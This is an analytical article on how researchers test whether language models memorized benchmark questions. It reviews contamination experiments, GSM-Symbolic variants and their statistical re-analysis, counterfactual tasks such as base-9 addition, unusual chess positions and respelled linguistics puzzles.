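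The phrase "natural rate" is a slight overstatement. Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the rate comes from MBPP, a benchmark of elementary programming exercises. Taken literally, the rate also implies that duplicates of MBPP's 257 test problems make up about a tenth of all the training texts, unless many texts match several problems at once. That seems high for data drawn mostly from web pages. However, Spiesberger and colleagues expect commercial training sets to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, because developers now use language models to rewrite existing material on a large scale. The experiment shows what happens when a benchmark is as heavily duplicated as MBPP seems to be, but few other benchmarks have been measured for duplicates.

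The timing of exposure also matters, because models forget. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Even minor contamination raised scores when the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. With more than five times as much data, the advantage could disappear even for questions the model had seen 144 times. Many current models are trained on far more data per parameter than that, so a test question that appears early in training may not affect their scores.

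This eases concern about old web pages more than about post-training, which comes last and so gives the model little time to forget. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of both programming benchmarks in the post-training data as well. A model may also forget particular answers sooner than it loses a general familiarity with the type of question.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied memorization without changing the data at all. They changed the training loss instead. A model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Memory Dial adds a second, sharpened loss that first divides the raw scores by a small number, 0.1 in the main experiments. The total is

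loss = (1 − *α*) × standard loss + *α* × sharpened loss,

where *α* runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the right one trails the wrong one by one unit. The standard loss is then 1.3, but the sharpened loss is 10, because the division turns the deficit of one unit into ten. If the right token leads by one unit, the standard loss is 0.3 and the sharpened loss is almost zero. A higher *α* therefore puts more pressure on the model to make the exact training text its first choice.

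The researchers trained six models, with between 82 million and 27 billion parameters, at six settings of *α*. For each of five benchmarks, they put 50 questions with their answers into the training data and held out 950. Accuracy on the planted questions rose with *α* for every model on every benchmark. From the lowest *α* to the highest, the average increase was about 10 points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed.

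Within each family of models, then, the score gap tracked memorization, as testers usually hope it does. In the MuSR experiment, by contrast, exposure had a large effect but produced no gap. This is probably because Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked solutions to problems built on the same plan, while Zhang and Emami planted bare answers to varied questions about science and everyday life, which share less that a model could learn. The models in *Memory Dial* are also old by current standards, and they memorize something even at *α* = 0, so the dial can only add to memorization.

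Zhang and Emami attribute the effect to a feedback loop in which training strengthens predictions that are already fairly confident. The measured effect doesn't depend on this explanation, which fits their formula poorly. In the formula, the extra push is largest when another token is more likely than the right one, and it almost vanishes once the right token is clearly the most likely.

### Giving every model the same practice

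A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's own questions, as Olmo 3's developers did with MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term also covers adding question-and-answer material to pretraining and choosing the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They treat the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons misleading when some models have trained on the task more than others.

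The evidence comes from 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices, and fitted the equation

accuracy = *r* + *b* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*.

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the level above which more computing power begins to help, and *b* is the rate at which it helps. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

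The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models on the practice material. This recreated an advantage of about the same size, which disappeared once all the models had been fine-tuned on it.

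The researchers also checked whether the newer models had simply memorized MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage under the usual scoring method, which doesn't present the options as a multiple-choice question. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Leaked answers to ARC or HellaSwag wouldn't explain why the advantage depended on the format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

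That argument is convincing for MMLU but weaker for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 worked problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the style of a test. If the newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining, this training could have let the older ones catch up, and the closing of the gap wouldn't show that the original lead was superficial.

Developers can also openly choose training data to match benchmarks, and this can evidently improve a model beyond those benchmarks, at least when the set of target tasks is broad. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark training examples and kept the closest. Across more than 500 models, this matched the results of a strong existing selection method given about 2.1 times the computing power. When the researchers selected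 data using one set of benchmarks and tested on another, their method still did at least as well as the existing ones.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal practice on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after it.

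The better agreement suggests that much of the earlier conflict came from uneven preparation. It may also partly reflect the wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, since the main factor behind the scores correlated well with the computing power used in pretraining. Agreement that a model is better than one 200 times smaller is little evidence that there would be agreement about two leading models of similar size.

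Equal practice also requires that the tester can train the models and has suitable training questions, which some benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of a training set. The method brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, closer together, while rankings that already agreed stayed largely the same.

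Moritz Hardt, a coauthor of both studies of equal practice, has since argued in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, more than the scores themselves. The clearest support comes from image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts that when researchers created new test sets for ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models barely changed. Those models had all trained on the same data, but language models haven't. In an earlier essay, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt compares language models to students who have prepared unequally for an exam. He adjusts for this by fine-tuning every model on the same material. According to Quanta Magazine's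 *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarking "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

A reliable ranking is enough for someone choosing which model to adapt to a task. It doesn't show whether the best model reasons or is good enough to trust with a particular job. Equal practice also makes every model familiar with the type of question before the test, so the results can't show how any of them would handle a type they hadn't practised.

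## Altered versions of published test questions

Anyone who can query a model can change a published question and see whether the model still answers correctly, whereas planting questions in training data requires control over the model's training, which outsiders rarely have. Researchers have most often altered questions from GSM8K, which has been public since 2021. Its problems require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so a model that solves the original but not the variant probably knows the necessary mathematics.

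### How researchers make variants

One problem of this kind is about a call from a phone booth. Each minute costs $0.60, the price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, and the model has to work out the cost of a 60-minute call. The first 10 minutes cost $6 and the other 50 cost $25, so the answer is $31. To make a template, a researcher replaces the numbers with variables. The call costs *a* dollars a minute for the first *n* minutes and *b* dollars a minute after that, and it lasts *t* minutes. The answer is

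*na* + (*t* − *n*)*b*.

A program can now choose new values and calculate the new answer, but not every combination makes sense. The second price has to be lower than the first, because the question says that the price drops, and the call has to last longer than *n* minutes. Other templates need numbers that divide evenly, so that nobody ends up with a third of a cookie. Here are two instances of the phone template:

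| | *n* | *a* | *b* | *t* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | $0.60 | $0.50 | 60 | $6 + $25 = $31 |
| Variant | 15 | $0.80 | $0.40 | 40 | $12 + $10 = $22 |

Like the baker's rolls example, this variant catches a model that recites the stored answer, $31, but not one that puts the new numbers into a stored solution. The same technique works for harder mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) describes Functional-MATH as a set of hand-written templates, based on problems from the MATH benchmark, that can produce endless versions requiring the same skills.

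Researchers also reword questions, move the same calculation into a different story, or add a detail that doesn't affect the answer. They may also add a condition that changes the answer. For example, if the phone company cuts the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the 60-minute call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers that to $18. The most drastic edits change the problem so that the original method no longer works.

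### The GSM-Symbolic study

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most of the models were small open ones, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*.

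For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the 50 new sets. The difference was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, and larger for others, such as Gemma 2 9B. Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, changing the numbers lowered it, and adding clauses lowered it further. Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's differed by about 15.

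Adding irrelevant details to the questions lowered accuracy the most. Every model's accuracy dropped, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, and it generally didn't recover even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

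Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They hypothesized that current models can't do this and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data. They also suggested contamination as one reason models did better on the original questions.

The variation between sets is weak evidence for this hypothesis. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. A range of 12 to 15 points is therefore unsurprising. The models did solve some instances of a template and fail others, but any solver that makes occasional mistakes would do the same.

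Some of the variants are also faulty. The researchers checked every template against its original question, read ten random variants of each, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks missed a question about a man who catches six cod and wants to sell them by weight. The question, quoted in *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. Presumably the original had three fish, and the template changed a number that should have stayed fixed. A model is marked correct if it adds up the three weights and wrong if it points out that the others are missing. One faulty template in 100 can lower a careful model's score by a full point, which matters when the whole drop is only a point or two.

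### The statistical re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. They analysed each model's answers with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = *u* + *βV*.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The term *u* is the baseline for the template, and *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. If *β* is negative, the language model does worse on variants than on originals from the same template. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers redrew the set of templates at random 2,000 times and refitted the equation each time. This prevents 50 variants of one question from counting as 50 independent observations.

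Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant for only 8 models. Testing 20 models raises the chance of a false positive, and after a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still had a significant drop, from 60% to 40%.

The other 12 models may also have lost accuracy, because each answered only 100 original questions, and a real drop of 5 points can easily go undetected in a sample that small. The drops in 19 out of 20 models are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models answered the same questions, and anything that made the originals easier would have helped them all.

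The original questions did have one such advantage, smaller numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the variants' numbers in a similar range and reported no significant increase, but Długosz and colleagues found that they were systematically larger. They measured a question's "number load" by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The baker's problem, with 6 trays, 8 rolls and 29 sales, has a load of 3.1. With 60 trays, 80 rolls and 290 sales, the load would be 6.1, because each added zero raises it by 1.

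After the researchers added this measure to their equation, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models. They conclude that large numbers explain half of the remaining cases. That conclusion is a little too strong, because an effect can lose significance without shrinking much. For the small model gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after. Number size explains more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, where the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

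Phi-2 provides the clearest evidence that arithmetic was the problem. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program for each problem and then ran the program, it solved 63% of the originals and 67% of the variants. It could evidently set up the calculation for new numbers but often made mistakes when doing the arithmetic itself. The researchers don't count such mistakes as failures of reasoning. For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, they found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns.

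The re-analysis undermines the claim that the main GSM-Symbolic results show a general inability to reason. It provides little evidence about the study's most dramatic results, because it left out the questions with extra or irrelevant clauses. It also left out the closed models and all models released since the original study, and its largest model has 27 billion parameters.

### Irrelevant details

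*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-details test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, hadn't released the questions, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write an irrelevant detail for each of 945 GSM-Symbolic problems. The drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original study, where GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

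GPT-5.5 then judged whether each detail was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed was a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, because a reasonable solver might use that figure. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. This was also true of the GPT-4o version that was current when the original study came out, so progress since 2024 can't explain the difference.

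According to the article, people normally mention things for a reason, so someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may not want them counted, and a model that subtracts them is guessing what the questioner meant. This explanation is plausible, although the kiwi question has only one answer if taken literally.

One weakness of the study is that a language model decided which details were clearly irrelevant, so it may have removed the ones that confuse language models. Claude Opus 4.6 made a second selection and kept 36% of the details instead of 12%. The two models agreed only weakly, but the drop disappeared with either selection. Human judges would provide a more independent check, and a larger set of questions could reveal an effect too small to detect with 117.

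### New stories with the same arithmetic

Singh and colleagues wanted variants that differ more from the originals but don't need new answers. They had language models write new versions of the same 100 GSM8K questions. In some prompts, they gave the model only the worked answer and asked for a question to match it. In others, they gave it the question and asked for a new story with the same numbers. For example, a question in which Susan bakes 100 cookies for her 6 nephews and her husband eats 4 became one in which Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for her 6 cousins and 4 of them spoil.

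A program checked that the numbers matched, a language model checked the answers, and the researchers discarded variants that were too similar to the original or to each other. People then reviewed every remaining variant, which left 685.

Three language models that took no part in the main test then attempted each variant. When all three solved a variant, the researchers kept it only if its similarity to the original fell within a certain range. In the medium setting, which the paper uses for its main results, this left 300 variants. Singh and colleagues tested 14 model configurations (12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort), and all did significantly worse on these variants than on the originals, by 4.0 points on average.

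This result is hard to interpret because the filter removes many of the questions that models find easy. The strictest setting removes every variant that all three models solved, so at least one model got each remaining variant wrong. The researchers compared the filtered variants with all 100 originals, including the easy ones. This comparison would show a drop even if the new stories were no harder on average. The table gives the average loss in points for different versions of the filter. GSM-Plus is another set of GSM8K variants, with new numbers, changed operations, rewording and irrelevant details.

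| Variants | No filter | Medium | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| New story on top of GSM-Symbolic | 4.0 | 8.3 | 26.2 |
| New story on top of GSM-Plus | 5.0 | 13.5 | 27.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the effects add up when new stories are combined with other changes. Without the filter, this is doubtful for GSM-Plus, which lowered the models' scores by 5.4 points on its own, slightly more than it did with new stories. GSM-Symbolic on its own lowered scores by 2.4 points, so the new stories seem to have added to the drop there.

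The unfiltered loss of 2.3 points is a better estimate of how much a new story lowers scores, and it was statistically significant for 11 of the 14 configurations. But not all of this loss is evidence of memorization, because even some of the unfiltered questions are harder than the originals. In one problem, a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left, while in another version she has 1% of her money left, which adds a step. Singh and colleagues list such indirect wording, along with mixtures of cents and dollars, among the main reasons for failure.

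A single faulty variant provides more direct evidence. The original problem mixes two drinks, one of them four-sixths water, and the right answer is 14 liters of water. The variant changed four-sixths to 60%, which lowers the right answer to 13.4. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14. It multiplied by two-thirds, which appears nowhere in the variant, and used the layout of GSM8K's published solutions. This is very hard to explain unless the model recalled the original. The variant was meant to keep the old answer, and if it had, the same recall would have earned full marks.

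The researchers also applied their method to three benchmarks other than GSM8K, using two models. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, released in 2022, but showed no consistent change on LogicBench, from 2024, and rose slightly on NLR-BIRD, from November 2025. Memorization of the oldest benchmark would produce this pattern, but so could flaws in the new questions. In the example from BIG-Bench Hard, a restaurant has a happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and serves dinner from 5pm to 10pm, and the model has to choose the period that covers both. The right answer, 2pm to 10pm, is not among the options, and the option marked correct is 2pm to 8pm.

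### What stronger models lose

Singh and colleagues also report results for each model, and some edits have little effect on the stronger ones. The table shows how many points four reasoning models lost. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were run at medium reasoning effort, and the new stories were unfiltered.

| Edit | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
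| New names and numbers | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| New story | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GSM-Plus | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Rewording caused no statistically significant loss for any model, and new names and numbers caused one only for GPT-5.1. All four models had significant losses on GSM-Plus, but it combines several edits, so its total doesn't show which of them caused the losses. For clearly irrelevant details, the best recent figure is a loss of 0 to 2 points in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have released stronger models since these studies, and those may lose less.

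These small losses suggest that the models are reliable on primary-school arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about memorization. The four models solve roughly 97% of the original questions, so the ceiling effect would keep the gap small even if they had memorized all of GSM8K.

### Edits that break the old method

*MATH-Perturb* compares two kinds of edit to problems from the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark. After a simple edit, the original solution method still works. A hard edit changes about as little of the wording but makes that method fail.

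A quadratic equation shows the difference between a simple edit and a hard one. The solutions of *x*² − 7*x* + 10 = 0 are 2 and 5, and their sum, 7, is the coefficient of *x* with its sign reversed. A simple edit might change the equation to *x*² − 9*x* + 14 = 0, where the same rule gives the right answer, 9. A hard edit might change the original to *x*² − 7|*x*| + 10 = 0, where |*x*| is the size of *x* without its sign. This equation has four solutions, 2, −2, 5 and −5, and their sum is 0. A model that overlooks the vertical bars and applies the same rule still answers 7.

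Comparing simple and hard edits addresses a weakness of ordinary templates, which a model can pass by adapting a stored solution. It also helps rule out mere sensitivity to wording, because a model that handles the simple edit but fails an equally small hard one is unlikely to be failing only because the wording changed.

Difficulty remains a problem because the new method is usually harder than the old one. *MATH-Perturb* acknowledges that its hard edits require more difficult skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) likewise describes them as making the problems more complex. A lower score on the hard versions may therefore mean that the model kept using the old method, or that it detected the change but couldn't solve the new problem. The wrong answers help distinguish these cases. If most of them are what the old method would give, like the 7 in the example, the model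 probably failed to detect that the method no longer applied. If they are scattered, the problems may have been too hard.

A high shortcut rate doesn't prove that the model had seen the original question. It may have learned the rule from thousands of other quadratic equations and applied it carelessly, which would be a failure of reasoning without contamination.

### Does memorized material fail abruptly?

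Some researchers measure how performance declines as the changes grow, instead of comparing one original with one variant. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, call the underlying idea the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which holds that a model's performance collapses after a small change to material it has memorized but declines gradually on material it has understood. To illustrate it, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem it had memorized and a BBC text too recent to be in its training data. As they corrupted the texts further, performance dropped suddenly on the poem and slowly on the BBC text.

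To measure this, they make a series of increasingly altered versions of a prompt, collect three answers to each, and record the average performance *P* at every level *k*. The sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

sensitivity = max(*P*ₖ − *P*ₖ₊₁).

Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.35 and 0.30 at four successive levels, and another scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Both lose 0.60 in total, but the first model's largest single drop is 0.53, while the second's is 0.20. According to the hypothesis, the first model is more likely to have memorized the material.

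Djiré and colleagues applied the measure to 8 open code models and 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems included in its training data, which fits the hypothesis well. Many people suspect that Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, have leaked into training data. Sensitivity was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, and on Defects4J it was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other benchmarks for repairing programs. The researchers take this as a sign that the models may have learned general skills from this material instead of memorizing it.

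Low sensitivity has other possible causes, though. A model's score can't fall much if it already does badly on the unaltered questions, or if it gives the same answer whatever the code looks like. A model may also recall a memorized answer despite small changes to the question, as Opoku and Banahene found with paraphrases of leaked questions. Llama 4 Maverick did this on the drinks problem, even though the change in wording made the recalled answer wrong. A benchmark that has leaked in many versions might therefore produce low sensitivity, so the results for Defects4J and CVEFixes don't rule out contamination.

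High sensitivity is also ambiguous, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may fail on an altered prompt when it has too little knowledge of the subject. Sensitivity also varied with the type of task. It was below 0.3 for summarizing code but between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing software tests, and there is no obvious reason why models should have memorized so much more of one than the other.

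Models can also fail abruptly when the question stays the same but the rest of the prompt or its format changes. In the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic, Llama 3 8B solved 55% of the original questions with the usual worked examples in the prompt. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in those examples in two other styles, it solved 21% and 16%, often because it returned no answer. Such differences in prompts may also help explain why their scores differed from those of Mirzadeh and colleagues by up to 22 points for the same models on the same 100 questions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites an earlier finding that changing the format alone can move accuracy on a task by up to 76 points.

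In her own experiment, Golsefid tested seven types of change separately, including paraphrases, spelling mistakes, new layouts, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, each at five levels. She expanded the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests and tried them on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model phi4-mini. She defined a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy was less than 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions.

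The stronger models still did well when questions were reworded, misspelled or laid out differently. Extra material in the prompt sharply reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy but not Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Accuracy fell sharply for all four models when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as an added command to ignore the problem as stated. The models also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They usually recognized when a question lacked essential information.

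The point at which models failed depended on the type of change. If memorizing the same questions had caused all these failures, a model should have struggled with most changes to their wording. A model that obeys a misleading command has trouble deciding which instructions to follow, and it would probably have the same trouble with a new question that it could not have memorized.

For a more decisive test of the hypothesis, a researcher could train a model on half of a set of questions, alter both halves in the same gradual steps, and check whether performance falls more abruptly on the half the model has seen. The decline on the unseen half would show how much of the drop comes from format and difficulty. Without this comparison, an abrupt failure is a reason to investigate a benchmark further, but it can't establish that the model memorized it.

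## Familiar tasks under changed rules

A word problem with new numbers still follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so a model can often solve it using patterns it learned from similar problems. Some researchers instead take a skill that appears often in training data and change a convention it depends on, so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. A model with a general grasp of the skill should be able to adapt, while one that reproduces familiar patterns should fail.

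### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, designed 11 tasks of this kind, which they call counterfactual tasks. In one, the model adds two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so that "10" means nine. To add 27 and 62, the solver starts with the right column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, so they write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. (In base 10, this is 25 + 56 = 81, or 9 × 9.) A model that adds in base 10 out of habit answers 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

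A model might also fail because it ignored or misread the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier task, the counterfactual comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 isn't using base 9. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when prompted to think step by step.

| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
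|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Misunderstanding the rule explains only part of the drop, because GPT-4 would still have solved about 81% of the base-9 sums if it had mishandled each of the two columns 10% of the time. GPT-4 also did better in base 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though base 16 needs six extra digit symbols, so difficulty doesn't explain the order of the scores very well. Base 16 probably appears more often in training data because programmers use it.

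Accuracy dropped similarly on other tasks. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 that list positions in a programming language start at 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at predicting what short programs would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. When they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%. But on most tasks the models still beat chance under the new rules, and models that did better on the ordinary version usually did better on the changed one too. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model.

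Wu and colleagues also tried putting solved examples in the prompt. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88.4%. They stress that this was still below its 99.9% in base 10, but the improvement is just as informative, because it shows that GPT-4 could do most base-9 additions once it had seen the procedure written out. Its main problem was adapting the familiar procedure without help.

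These results are from early 2023, before reasoning models. In a 2026 test with a scrambled alphabet, described below, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved over 97% of the problems. Recent models have done less well on unusual chess positions and respelled language puzzles.

### Chess positions without precedents

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules of chess unchanged and varied how familiar the positions were. They used three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the familiar set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any resulting position found in the database. For the unfamiliar set, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces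 per side on random squares.

The models had to recommend the best move. The chess program Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), up to a maximum of 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000.

With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per legal move in familiar chess positions, about a quarter of what random legal moves would lose. In unfamiliar positions, at least 70% of the moves the GPT models proposed without extended reasoning were illegal, and none of the models played better than random even when only legal moves were counted.

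Progress between generations was also slowest on the unfamiliar positions. The table shows how much the average loss fell from one model to the next. The last column combines the study's figures for the new generation and for the added reasoning.

| Positions | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | GPT-4o to GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-4o to GPT-5, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 71% | 70% | 93% |
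| Intermediate | 35% | 11% | 87% |
| Unfamiliar | 9% | 6% | 67% |

Pleiss and colleagues take the first two columns as a sign that newer models improve mostly where they have many examples to draw on. That seems right for answers given with little reasoning. But reasoning was one of GPT-5's main additions, and the middle column mostly excludes it. With moderate reasoning, the improvement on unfamiliar positions is about two-thirds instead of 6%.

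The researchers also argue that reasoning is less effective in unfamiliar positions because each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by only 3.8%, compared with 22.5% in familiar ones. This measure is misleading because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per unfamiliar position and 3,400 per familiar one. Even if it had played every unfamiliar position perfectly, the reduction would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

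Pleiss and colleagues point out that the illegal moves are better evidence, because the same rules decide which moves are legal in every position. But checks complicate the comparison. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must deal with the attack immediately. The player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others, so it could apply the rules to an unfamiliar board almost without error unless it had to notice a check.

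Two other recent models did badly when they used little reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 52% of the unfamiliar positions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72%. Claude's figure was partly due to a limit on answer length, and was 54% without the answers that reached the limit.

### Linguistics puzzles in a new spelling

The UK Linguistics Olympiad is a contest for school pupils. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in a foreign language with their translations, and contestants work out the grammar and translate new ones. They don't need to know the language, but a model that already knows it can skip the reasoning.

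To prevent this, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, consistently swapped the letters in the foreign words of 82 of these problems and removed the languages' names. The grammar stayed the same, but the words no longer matched anything the model had memorized.

Exchanging letters at random could make a problem unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. The vowels in each pair sound alike in ways that help a solver find the rule, so for this problem the researchers allowed whole pairs to be swapped but not split. They wrote such rules by hand for every problem, and two medallists from the international competition confirmed that a sample of the respelled problems could still be solved by the same steps.

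The best models' scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the respelled ones, and GPT-5 ranked first. Scores fell especially far for some widely spoken languages, by 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. Khouja and colleagues also tested models without the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original answers right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it had simply translated an English sentence into Welsh.

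A model can know Welsh without having seen the contest's answers, so the drop doesn't show that the models had memorized them. The researchers also tested some models on five problems from 2025 that the organizers had not yet put online, and the drop was similar. Five problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that knowledge of the languages accounts for much of the drop.

### Does a new rule just add work?

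A changed rule can make a task harder even for someone who understands the rule perfectly, because they have to suppress a habit and keep the new rule in mind. A language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also break the text into unusual pieces. Wu and colleagues accept that they can't make every pair of tasks equally hard. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. They expect people would also do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time, though they didn't test this.

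Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 volunteers to the original or respelled versions of six fairly easy problems. Those with the respelled versions did 5.7% worse. Reasoning models did 5.8% worse on the same respelled problems, so the extra work of reading an unfamiliar spelling could account for these models' whole drop on easy problems. The trial can't show whether the same is true of hard ones.

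Pleiss and colleagues cite a chess experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which players had to detect checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual piece symbols. The players became slower, but their error rate stayed below 1%. This supports the idea that an unfamiliar format slows people down more than it reduces their accuracy, at least in a task much simpler than choosing a move.

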